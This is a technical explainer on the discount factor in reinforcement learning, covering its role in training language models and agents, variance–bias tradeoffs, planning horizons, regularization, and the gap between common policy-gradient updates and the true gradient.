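Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning mostly do not discount. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that few researchers have explored other values. A step is usually one token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete response. The model typically receives one reward at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Responses have a maximum length, so the return is finite without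 discounting.

With the default of 0.99 from video games, the first token of a 1,000-token response would receive only about 0.00004 of the final reward. This share would be smaller still in a longer response, even if the answer was equally good. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount factor below 1 could therefore be a simple way to keep responses short, and Ayoub and colleagues have used one to shorten models' reasoning.

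The same pressure can do harm when a task needs many steps. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which a model carries out requests such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. In each step, or turn, the model issues a command and sees the result. The training software then checks how much of the task is complete. The model earns a small reward for progress, loses some for undoing it, and receives an additional reward of 1 for completing the task.

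Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1. They also compared these values for GiGPO, an earlier method that normally uses 0.95, after giving it the same progress rewards. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. The baseline is GRPO, a standard method that gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 | GRPO |
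|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |

The evidence against discounting is strong for the two larger models. At both sizes, ProCredit did worse than the baseline with γ = 0.95 and better with γ = 1. For the smallest model the gain was only 3 points, about as large as the variation between the discounted runs. GiGPO gained 17 points at the largest size just from removing its discount. According to Ma and colleagues, GiGPO's developers had adopted 0.95 without testing alternatives.

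They explain the losses by what they call a length tax. Suppose a model adds one turn that neither helps nor harms, such as looking something up again. All later rewards now arrive one turn later. If those rewards were worth D from the viewpoint of an earlier turn, they are now worth γD, so

loss of credit = D − γD = (1−γ)D

At γ = 0.95, each additional turn before a reward reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for it by 5%, whether the additional turn is wasteful or essential. If the final reward is 1, the first turn receives a credit of 0.70 when the model finishes in 8 turns, but only 0.46 when it takes 16. At γ = 1, additional turns don't reduce the credit.

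During training, ProCredit compares groups of attempts at the same task. When every attempt in a group succeeds, they all have the same undiscounted total score, so comparing whole attempts gives no signal. The only signal then comes from a second comparison, between individual turns, where Ma and colleagues applied γ. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of such groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the figure fell to between 5% and 16%.

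With discounting, the models learned to take fewer turns, and their performance suffered most on tasks that needed many. On the hardest tasks, discounting reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's average number of turns from 31 to 24 and its success rate from 19% to 10%. Its success rate fell from 79% to 65% on tasks of medium difficulty and by nearly 7 points on easy tasks, although the smallest model lost almost nothing on the easy ones.

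The reward for quick successes explains only part of the drop in completion rates. When the researchers discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, they fell by about 4 points at each of the two larger sizes, compared with 10 and 14 points when the researchers discounted everything. Most of the drop therefore appeared only when they also discounted groups that contained failures.

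Different rewards in a single training run may also need different discount factors. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to work through mathematics problems in writing before answering. They rewarded correct answers and penalized repetition, which the model had begun to use to lengthen its reasoning on hard problems.

The researchers calculated each token's advantage, which is how much better it is than the model's average choice at that point. They discounted each type of later reward or penalty at its own rate, added them up, and subtracted the value the model expected. If the discount factor is 0.95 for repetition and 1 for correctness, a repetition penalty 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.006, while the reward for a correct answer at the same distance keeps its full weight. The penalty therefore affects mostly the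 tokens close to the repetition, and the reward applies to all the reasoning that led to the answer.

In their experiments, this arrangement worked best with a low discount factor for repetition and a high one for correctness. When they lowered the discount factor for correctness, the model became less accurate and switched approaches more often, quickly abandoning any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. Yeo and colleagues call this short-term thinking and suggest that it arose because only the few tokens just before a correct answer received much reward, so training undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible.

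## Why a smaller discount factor can make learning easier

Training with a discount factor below 1 can help an engineer who wants the highest undiscounted score, even though the agent then optimizes a different objective, because distant rewards are hard to learn from. Much of what happens between an action and a distant reward is luck, and an agent with little experience predicts poorly that far ahead.

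### Noise in the return

Suppose a game agent scores a point on step 800 of an episode. Any of its earlier actions may have helped, but most probably made no difference. The credit assignment problem is working out which actions helped. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues attribute this problem to the long delay between actions and their effects on reward (*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, 2015).

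Policy gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if a high return followed it. They average over many episodes so that other influences on the return cancel out. The number of episodes they need depends on the variance of the return.

A simple model shows how γ changes that variance. Let the reward at each step contain random noise with a variance of 1, independent of the noise at other steps. Discounting multiplies the noise t steps ahead by γᵗ, and therefore its variance by γ²ᵗ. Variances of independent quantities add up, so over n steps

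variance = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = (1 − γ²ⁿ)/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 1 the sum is n, so the variance over 1,000 steps is 1,000. It falls to about 433 at γ = 0.999 and about 50 at γ = 0.99.

Discounting also shrinks the effects that the algorithm must detect. If an action adds 1 point to the reward d steps later, it adds γᵈ to the discounted return. Averaging the return over N episodes divides its variance by N, so the typical error in the average falls to the size of the effect when N reaches the original variance divided by γ²ᵈ. The last two columns of the table give this value of N.

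| γ | Variance of the return | Weight of a reward 500 steps away | Episodes needed, effect 10 steps away | Episodes needed, effect 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 433 | 0.61 | 441 | 1,177 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.007 | 61 | 1.2 million |

With γ = 0.99, the algorithm detects the nearby effect in a sixteenth of the episodes it would need without discounting, but it has almost no chance of detecting the distant one. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how long the important effects take to appear.

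Noise in real tasks is rarely independent from step to step, since a lucky start can raise every later reward. In the extreme case where the same random amount, with variance 1, is added to the reward at every step, the variance of the return over 1,000 steps is a million at γ = 1 and about 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Discounting reduces the variance about a hundredfold in this case, compared with about twentyfold when the noise is independent.

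### The discount factor and λ

Schulman and colleagues aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward and use γ only as an algorithm parameter that reduces variance but adds bias. They consider bias more harmful than variance because it can make an algorithm converge to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

Their method, generalized advantage estimation, has a second parameter, λ (lambda), that also trades variance against bias. The method starts from the difference between the learning target and the current guess:

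e = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive e means that the step went better than expected. To estimate the advantage of an action, the method adds up these differences from that step onward, with shrinking weights:

advantage ≈ e₀ + γλe₁ + (γλ)²e₂ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first difference and relies on V for everything that happens later. With λ = 1, the sum equals the discounted return the agent actually received, minus V(s). Errors in V no longer bias the result, but the estimate includes all the noise in the later rewards.

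γ and λ are not interchangeable, even though they appear as a product. For example, suppose pressing a button yields 10 points twenty steps later and not pressing it yields nothing. The table shows how much better pressing appears than not pressing, first when V is accurate and then when V is still zero everywhere.

| Setting | Accurate V | V still zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, λ = 0.95 | 10 | 3.6 |
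| γ = 0.95, λ = 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If V is accurate and γ is 1, the next state's value rises as soon as the agent presses the button, so the first difference already contains the full credit and λ removes none of it. With γ = 0.95, the value itself is too small, so even a perfect V gives the button press too little credit. Schulman and colleagues note that λ causes bias only when the value function is inaccurate, whereas γ causes it regardless.

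This probably explains why λ worked best at lower values than γ in their experiments. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best results came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. The walker acted 100 times a second, so these values of γ gave it an effective horizon of one to two seconds, while episodes lasted up to 20 seconds.

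Researchers now give the same reasons for discounting when they train generative models. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) introduces γ "to improve credit assignment" when training models that turn random noise into a finished sample, such as an image, over many small steps. Discounting gives the early steps less credit for the final result.

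*A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses γ more selectively. The language model receives a reward for its complete response and a penalty at each token for departing from the behaviour it should imitate. The formula discounts later penalties, which reduces the variance, but keeps the final reward at full weight.

Another option is to use two discount factors at once. In *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, Tang, Rowland and colleagues derive a family of objectives that lie between the value functions for a lower and a higher discount factor. They report that algorithms based on this idea performed better in experiments.

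### How fast the environment forgets

Ignoring distant rewards does little harm if the agent's present action hardly affects them. Schulman and colleagues express this effect as the change an action makes in the expected reward at each later step. If the change fades within about 1/(1−γ) steps, discounting introduces little error.

Baxter and Bartlett (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, had already stated a precise condition of this kind. They wanted to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited run, and they used a discount factor only to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy. Their condition depends on the mixing time τ, which is roughly the number of steps until it no longer matters where the agent started. After that, the chance of finding the agent in any given state is nearly the same for every starting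 point. The condition is

error in the gradient from discounting ≤ Cτ(1−γ)

where C is a constant that does not depend on γ. The error is therefore small when the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is much longer than the mixing time. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1C for an environment that forgets in 10 steps and 10C for one that takes 1,000.

The experience needed for a reliable estimate grows with τ/(1−γ)². Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the limit on the bias by a factor of 10 but multiplies the required experience by about 100. Engineers can rarely calculate the best compromise, because the mixing time is usually unknown and changes with the policy. Baxter and Bartlett present their condition to explain what γ does, not as a method for setting it.

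The gradient estimate does not need to be exact, either. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), a longer paper by the same two researchers, says that the expected estimate should at least lie within 90 degrees of the true gradient. A small step in such a direction still improves the policy.

Baxter and Bartlett tested their method on a task with three states, one of which gives 1 point per visit. In every state, one action leads to the rewarding state with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An action's influence on later rewards fades almost immediately, so the bias was low even for small discount factors, and they set γ to 0. Each action received credit only for the next reward. The agents still learned policies whose long-run average reward was close to the best possible, 0.8 points per step, because in this task the policy that maximises the next reward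 also maximises the long-run average.

### Planning with too little data

A smaller discount factor can also limit the damage from mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. Suppose an agent can take 5 points now or start a machine that gives 1 point per step until it breaks. The agent has seen the machine run for two steps without breaking, so it predicts that the machine will never break. In fact, the machine has a 50% chance of breaking after each step.

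With γ = 0.99, the agent values the machine at 100 points and starts it, although its true discounted value is only about 2. With γ = 0.75, it values the machine at 4 points and correctly takes the 5. The smaller γ gives less weight to later rewards, so wrongly assuming that the machine never breaks inflates the estimate less. If the machine does run forever, however, an agent that takes the 5 points loses 95 points of value, measured at γ = 0.99.

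Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues analyse this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). Their agent estimates the transition probabilities from data, treats the estimates as true, and finds the best policy for a discount factor γ. The researchers then judge that policy in the real environment with the evaluation discount factor γ_e. The planning loss is how far the policy's value falls below that of the best possible policy, measured from the starting state where the gap is largest.

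When the rewards are known and lie between 0 and R, they prove that with probability at least 1 − p

planning loss ≤ R[1/(1−γ_e) − 1/(1−γ)] + [2R/(1−γ)²] × √(ln(2SAΠ/p)/(2n))

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that are optimal at γ for at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed.

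The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead than the evaluation does. It equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, and it shrinks to zero as γ rises to γ_e. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ because a longer horizon increases the loss from each wrong prediction of the next state and gives these errors more steps to add up. More data makes the second term smaller, so the best γ rises.

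Π also grows with γ, and Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible model fits the noise in its data. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Barring ties, only one policy can then be optimal, so errors in the transition probabilities cannot affect the choice. As γ rises, Π never shrinks, and for γ close enough to 1 it includes at least A^(S−2) policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that Π appears to grow gradually, which makes γ useful for controlling overfitting.

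The bound is much too loose for choosing γ in practice. One example has 10 states, 2 actions, γ_e = 0.99, p = 0.05 and the largest possible Π, 1,024. With 10,000 samples of every action in every state, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 10 steps. Even there, it guarantees only a loss below 95R, and no policy can lose more than 100R. With a million samples, the bound is lowest at about 96 steps. The useful lesson is that more data justifies a longer horizon, here about ten times as long for a hundred times more data.

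Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of experience in each. As predicted, the best training discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost all of the problems. On average it was at most about 0.65, far below the evaluation discount factor of 0.99. These problems favour short horizons because each action moves the agent at random to one of only five states, so the action's effect on later states fades quickly.

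No fixed discount factor was best at every data size, so the researchers also tried choosing one by cross-validation. They planned with one part of the data and tested the policy on a model built from the rest. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed value at each size.

They found the same pattern in a program that had an accurate simulator but little computing time. It chose its moves by sampling possible futures up to a fixed depth. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the program sampled more futures per move, from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

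Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, connect the best horizon to the structure of the task. They conclude that a shorter horizon may help especially when the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment. Two situations that look identical to such an agent can lead to different futures, which makes its long-range predictions less reliable.

### Tetris and imperfect value estimates

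Even with unlimited data, an agent may be unable to store accurate values. Tetris has too many board positions to store in a table, so researchers estimate a position's value from a few features of the board. The natural discount factor in Tetris is 1, because removing a line is worth the same whenever it happens.

Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found that discounting still helped greatly. Their program removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and slightly more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, which gives an effective horizon of only six to eight steps. The score was the undiscounted number of lines, so training on a discounted objective improved performance on the original, undiscounted one.

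The standard explanation is that errors in value estimates do more damage at high discount factors. Baxter and Bartlett cite a result that if no estimate is off by more than ε, a policy that always picks the action with the best estimated outcome can lose up to 2γε/(1−γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99.

Petrik and Scherrer show that such bounds are too pessimistic near γ = 1 to explain the Tetris result by themselves. In one of their examples, the bound at γ = 0.999 is a thousand times the true error. They propose an additional explanation based on how rarely Tetris gives rewards. The board is ten squares wide and each piece has four squares, so the player can remove at most one line per 2.5 pieces on average, but errors in the estimates can enter at every step. Lowering γ should therefore reduce the accumulated error by more than it distorts the value of the rewards.

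Petrik and Scherrer's experiment shows a large improvement, but the calculation behind their argument is less convincing and only suggests why it happened. For a natural discount factor of 0.99, the calculation predicts a benefit from lowering γ by 0.1 or more only if each approximation can be off by at least 40% of the largest possible value. That is close to the error from giving every position the same middle value, which would be off by at most 50%.

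### A low discount factor as a penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact account of what a lower γ does to the one-step learning rule. A regularizer is an addition to a learning algorithm that discourages it from fitting accidents in its data, often by penalising large numbers. They prove that training with γ below γ_e gives the same sequence of value estimates as training with γ_e after three changes:

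- The algorithm subtracts the slope of a penalty wV(s)², where w = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ).
- Every reward is larger by a factor of γ_e/γ.
- The step size is γα/γ_e instead of α.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. The slope of the penalty is 2wV(s), or V(s)(γ_e − γ)/γ, so the modified rule changes the guess V(s) by

(γα/γ_e) × [(γ_e/γ)r + γ_eV(s′) − V(s) − V(s)(γ_e − γ)/γ]

The last two terms add up to −(γ_e/γ)V(s). Multiplying the bracket by γ/γ_e then leaves

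α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

which is the ordinary update with the lower discount factor.

For example, let γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.95. The penalty's weight is then about 0.021, the rewards grow by a factor of 1.042, and the step size shrinks to 0.96 of its original value. Suppose the reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 10, the current estimate is 8 and α is 0.1. The ordinary update with γ = 0.95 adds

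0.1 × (1 + 9.5 − 8) = 0.25

The modified update with γ_e = 0.99 adds

0.096 × (1.042 + 9.9 − 8 − 0.337) = 0.25

where 0.337 is the slope of the penalty. (If one writes the rule as a loss function, the squared prediction error needs a factor of ½ for these weights to hold, which the paper's own formula leaves out.)

The penalty shrinks every estimate toward zero, and shrinks larger ones more. This can keep a few lucky experiences from making one state look far better than the others. The penalty's weight is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5, up from 0.021.

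The result also makes it harder to infer an agent's preferences from its training code. One engineer might train with γ = 0.95, while another uses γ = 0.99 but adds a penalty and rescales the rewards. Given the same data in the same order, they would get identical value estimates. Anyone who measured the agent's patience by its discount factor would assign two different horizons to the same agent.

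Amit and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 randomly generated 4×4 grids, with γ_e = 0.99. The agent first estimated the values of a policy that chose its moves at random. When it had few runs to learn from, a lower discount factor made its estimates considerably more accurate. In a second test, the agent improved its policy over five rounds, and the best discount factor was again lower when there was less data. A standard regularizer, which penalises the squared parameters of the value function, helped about as much. Combining it with a lower discount factor could improve the results further.

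Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped more in grids that mixed slowly. They measured the total error after two runs of 50 steps. In a slowly mixing grid, runs that short cover the cells unevenly, so there is more estimation error for a lower γ to remove. This is compatible with Baxter and Bartlett's condition, which makes discounting safest when mixing is fast, because their condition concerns only the bias, which remains even with unlimited data.

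Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots on limited experience with an algorithm called TD3 and judged the final policies by their undiscounted return. A γ around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, while lower values were generally better with fewer steps. The results varied widely between robots, and the standard regularizer worked better than a lower γ in some cases and worse in others. The researchers therefore recommend searching for the best discount factor separately for each task and amount of data.

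### When a lower discount factor makes learning harder

Lowering γ helps less when the data is spread unevenly across states. The penalty applies only when the algorithm updates a state, so it has little effect on states the agent seldom visits and none on those it never visits, even though the estimates for these states are the least reliable. In the grid experiments, the benefit of lowering γ shrank as the data became less uniform, as did the benefit of the standard regularizer.

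*AdaGamma* (2026) develops a method for varying the discount factor γ by state, which offers more control than a single value. It also cites studies of offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. In those studies, γ controls both how pessimistic the agent is and how strongly the algorithm regularizes.

Delayed rewards are a second problem. In the noise calculation above, γ = 0.99 made an effect 500 steps away almost impossible to detect. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) shows that low discount factors can fail on delayed rewards even without noise or a shortage of data.

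One experiment used a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end, where going left was the best choice in every state, whatever the discount factor. The algorithm repeatedly updated every action in every state, so exploration did not affect the results. A table with a separate entry for each state worked well at all discount factors. The researchers then let neighbouring states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. The final policy was suddenly much worse when the discount factor fell below a threshold, and this threshold was higher when more states shared a parameter. The shared parameters could have represented the correct values exactly, but the algorithm did not learn them.

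A common explanation for poor performance at low γ is that the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best action, becomes too small. To test this, van Seijen and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 100, which made the gaps 100 times larger. They also added 100 to all action values, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values. Neither change made a significant difference.

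They concluded that the problem is how much the gap differs between states. Consider a version of the chain without randomness, where the left exit pays 1 point and the right exit pays nothing. In a state k steps from the left exit, going left is worth γᵏ⁻¹. Going right first wastes two steps and is worth γᵏ⁺¹. Hence, except next to the right exit,

action gap = γᵏ⁻¹(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, the gap between action values is about 1.5 times as large one step from the exit as it is 40 steps away. At γ = 0.5, it is about 550 billion times as large. When states with such different gaps share parameters, a tiny error in fitting the large values can reverse the choice between two actions whose values are almost equal.

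If the algorithm stores the logarithm of each value, the gap becomes −2 ln γ at every distance from the exit. Van Seijen and colleagues built a learning method on this idea, with adjustments for random outcomes and negative rewards. It performed much better at low discount factors than earlier methods, which suggests that part of the difficulty with low discount factors comes from how algorithms store values.

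However, a discount factor that is too high or too low can favour the wrong policy, and better learning cannot make up for that. Van Seijen and colleagues designed three small tasks in which an agent has 12 steps to collect objects, and compared the policies that are optimal for each discount factor. In the first task, the agent must accept a small loss to reach a large reward later, so high discount factors do best.

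In the second task, an agent with a high discount factor goes to the large object first and runs out of time before reaching the small one. With a low discount factor, it picks up the nearer, smaller object on the way and collects everything. In the third task, wind may blow the agent into a harmful object. An intermediate discount factor does best there because it balances that risk against the length of the detour around the object.

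## What policy-gradient algorithms optimise when they discount

Most implementations of policy gradient algorithms do not follow the gradient of the discounted return, because they apply the discount factor γ in only one of the two places where that gradient requires it. An engineer who sets γ = 0.99 in one of these implementations might wrongly expect it to maximise the return discounted at 0.99.

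The correct formula comes from the policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999. Counting steps from t = 0 at the start of the episode,

gradient of the discounted return = expected sum over t of γᵗψₜQₜ

Here ψₜ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make the action at step t more likely, and Qₜ is the expected discounted return after that action. Inside Qₜ, a reward that arrives k steps after the action has a weight of γᵏ. The outer factor γᵗ reduces this weight further, to γᵗ⁺ᵏ, because the objective discounts every reward from the start of the episode. Most implementations drop the outer factor:

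usual update = expected sum over t of ψₜQₜ

The table shows how much weight a reward has in the credit for an earlier action, with γ = 0.99.

| Action | Reward | Weight in the true gradient | Weight in the usual update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 10 steps later | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Step 500 | 10 steps later | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Step 0 | 510 steps later | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The usual update weights late actions as heavily as early ones, but it credits each action only with the rewards that follow fairly soon. *Classical Policy Gradient* (Thomas, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) says that algorithms typically drop the γ^t factor because including it, or setting γ to 1, results in poor performance. If the factor were included with γ = 0.99, every action after step 500 would have less than 1% of the weight of the first, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the second half of a thousand-step episode.

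If each state had its own parameters, these weights would affect only how fast the policy improved in each state. But a neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another. The weights then also affect which policy the agent learns.

### An update that is not a gradient

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, use a two-state task to prove that the usual update is generally not the gradient of any objective. In state 1, the agent continues to state 2 with probability σ(θ₁) and otherwise ends the episode. In state 2, it takes 1 point with probability σ(θ₂) and otherwise takes nothing, and the episode ends either way. Here σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1, and σ′ is its slope.

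The undiscounted return is therefore σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and the discounted return is γ times that, because the point arrives one step after the start.

| | Component for θ₁ | Component for θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted return | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | γσ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |
| Usual update | γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) | σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) |

The usual update matches the discounted gradient for θ₁ and the undiscounted gradient for θ₂. To check whether this mixture is a gradient, Nota and Thomas compare its cross-derivatives. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so the θ₁ component differentiated by θ₂ must equal the θ₂ component differentiated by θ₁. Here they are

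θ₁ component, differentiated by θ₂: γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

θ₂ component, differentiated by θ₁: σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

They differ by (1−γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive for all parameter values whenever γ is below 1, so the update is not the gradient of any function.

A round trip makes the contradiction concrete. If the update were the slope of some landscape, the climbs and descents along any closed path would cancel. Let γ be 0.9 and start with both probabilities at 0.2. Raise the probability of continuing to 0.8, then raise the probability of taking the point to 0.8, then lower each back to 0.2 in the same order. Adding up the slope along the path gives

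0.108 + 0.48 − 0.432 − 0.12 = 0.036

The starting point would have to be 0.036 higher than itself.

The update does no harm in this task because it raises both probabilities, which improves both returns. A learning rule can also be useful without being a gradient. Nota and Thomas point out that the one-step value update is not generally a gradient either, yet it reliably converges in some standard settings.

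### Exact updates that lead to the worst policy

In another example from the same paper, the usual update does lead to a bad policy. Each episode has three steps, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A rather than B in every state. The third reward depends on the action at the second step.

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
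| Always A | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
| Always B | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

The discount factor is 0, so the discounted return is the first reward, which averages 2p − 1. The undiscounted return averages 198p − 99. Always choosing A maximises both.

The usual update gives each action credit for its immediate reward only. At the first step, A earns 2 points more than B, which pushes the parameter toward A by 2p(1−p). At the second step B earns 4 points more, which pushes it toward B by 4p(1−p). The action at the third step makes no difference. The sum is

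−2p(1−p)

which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Even with no sampling noise, the updates drive p toward 0, the discounted return toward −1 and the undiscounted return toward −99. These are the worst possible values of both.

The true discounted gradient would give the second step no weight, and the undiscounted gradient would credit its action with the 100 points that follow. Either gradient would lead the agent to A. The usual update gives the second step full weight but doesn't credit its action with those 100 points.

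In this failure, the agent's policy is not the best even by discounted return, as it would be in ordinary short-sightedness. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar failures can occur at 0.99 or higher in long tasks. Neural networks also share parameters across states, so sharing one parameter in the example is less contrived than it may look.

### How far the theorem reaches

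Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight omitted the outer factor, and only one of the eight original papers mentioned the omission. Two of the papers, on A3C and ACKTR, wrongly described an update without the factor as the gradient of the expected discounted return.

The theorem concerns the average update in episodic tasks, computed with exact values and with states that the current policy visits. As Nota and Thomas make clear in a revision from October 2026, it does not cover everything these eight algorithms do. It generally holds, but not in tasks with one-step episodes, for example, where the outer factor is always 1. The problem also disappears at γ = 1, so it does not affect the many language models that researchers train without discounting.

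SAC and TD3 learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so they weight states differently. ACKTR estimates a natural gradient, which uses a different definition of the steepest direction. Thomas showed in 2014 that, in tasks that never end, natural-gradient updates without the outer factor can follow the gradient of the average reward, but only under a condition that later researchers consider strong.

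Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms, collects a batch of experience, builds a temporary objective from it, and takes several steps to improve that objective before collecting a new batch. While the data and value estimates stay fixed, the temporary objective is an ordinary function with a gradient. Because the objective changes with each batch, this alone does not show that a whole training run improves a single objective. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPO converges under standard theoretical assumptions by treating its updates as approximate gradient ascent and limiting the bias that builds up.

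### An approximate gradient of the undiscounted return

For practitioners who judge agents by undiscounted return, γ is only a training device. In *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Hu and Zhang call it "fictitious" in episodic tasks. In *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, Nota (2022) accordingly defends the usual update as a biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient.

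The defence begins by writing the undiscounted return in terms of discounted values V:

undiscounted return = expected value of V(s₀) + (1−γ)[V(s₁) + V(s₂) + …]

Each reward counts once in this sum. At γ = 0.9, for example, V(s₀) includes 81% of the reward that follows the third action, V(s₁) includes 90% and V(s₂) includes all of it. The reward's total weight is therefore 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

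Changing the policy changes both the values of the states and how often the agent visits them. The usual update accounts for the change in values but leaves out the change in visits. The part it leaves out is multiplied by 1−γ, so

error in the undiscounted gradient ≤ C(1−γ)

for some constant C. Nota proves that if γ rises toward 1 quickly enough as the step size shrinks, the algorithm regains the standard guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted return.

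This is a good reason to use the update with γ close to 1, but a weaker guarantee for an actual training run, because the error need not vanish when γ stops short of 1. OpenAI Five, for example, raised its discount factor only to about 0.9998. The constant in Nota's proof also grows with the number of states and the largest possible return, so it can be enormous in a complex task.

A small error at each update can also determine the final policy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that exact updates without the outer factor still converge to the maximum discounted return if the policy has separate parameters for each state and the task can start from any state. If a different policy maximises the undiscounted return, the agent does not learn it, however close γ is to 1. The same update can therefore lead to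 the best discounted policy or to one with poor discounted and undiscounted returns, depending on the task and on how states share parameters.

Wang and colleagues also find that dropping the factor can speed up learning. To predict when, they divide each state's share of the discounted weight by its share of the agent's time, both under the optimal policy, and average the ratios over the states. If the average is below 1, the usual update, which drops the factor, is eventually faster at the same step size. Suppose the agent spends 60% of its time in one state and 40% in another, and their shares of the discounted weight are 80% and 20%. The average of 0.8/0.6 and 0.2/0.4 is about 0.92, so the remaining error eventually becomes about 8% smaller than with the corrected update. In their neural-network experiments, training with and without the factor generally became more similar as γ approached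 1.

### Less noise or easier predictions

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues investigated why discounted value estimates help even when the goal is undiscounted. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), they trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks and scored it by undiscounted return. The best discount factor was always below 1.

Lower variance was the obvious explanation. To test whether it was the only one, the researchers replaced the discounted values with undiscounted reward totals over the next H steps, trying values of H from 16 to 1,024. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the longest horizon covered a whole episode. Lowering γ multiplies the noise in the next state's estimate by a smaller number, but reducing H shortens the horizon without this effect.

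When the network learned only the totals for horizons up to H, a horizon shorter than 1,024 usually worked best. Zhang and colleagues then made the network learn all 1,024 totals every time but used only the one for H steps, and 1,024 was almost always among the best choices of H. Noise in the targets cannot explain this difference, because the target for any given horizon was the same in both designs. They conclude that a shorter horizon can also make it easier for the network to learn useful internal features, although they do not claim that it always does.

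They also restored the outer factor and scored agents by discounted return, the objective for which that factor is mathematically correct. They tested two robots with six discount factors each, from 0.9 to 0.995. Ordinary PPO, which omits the outer factor, still did better in 8 of the 12 cases.

Their explanation is that the extra training on late steps improves the network's internal features. They tested this with a version of PPO that kept the outer factor for the policy but let late steps train the layers that the policy shares with a second output. In all eight of those cases, this version beat the one that simply restored the factor, and in five it roughly matched ordinary PPO.

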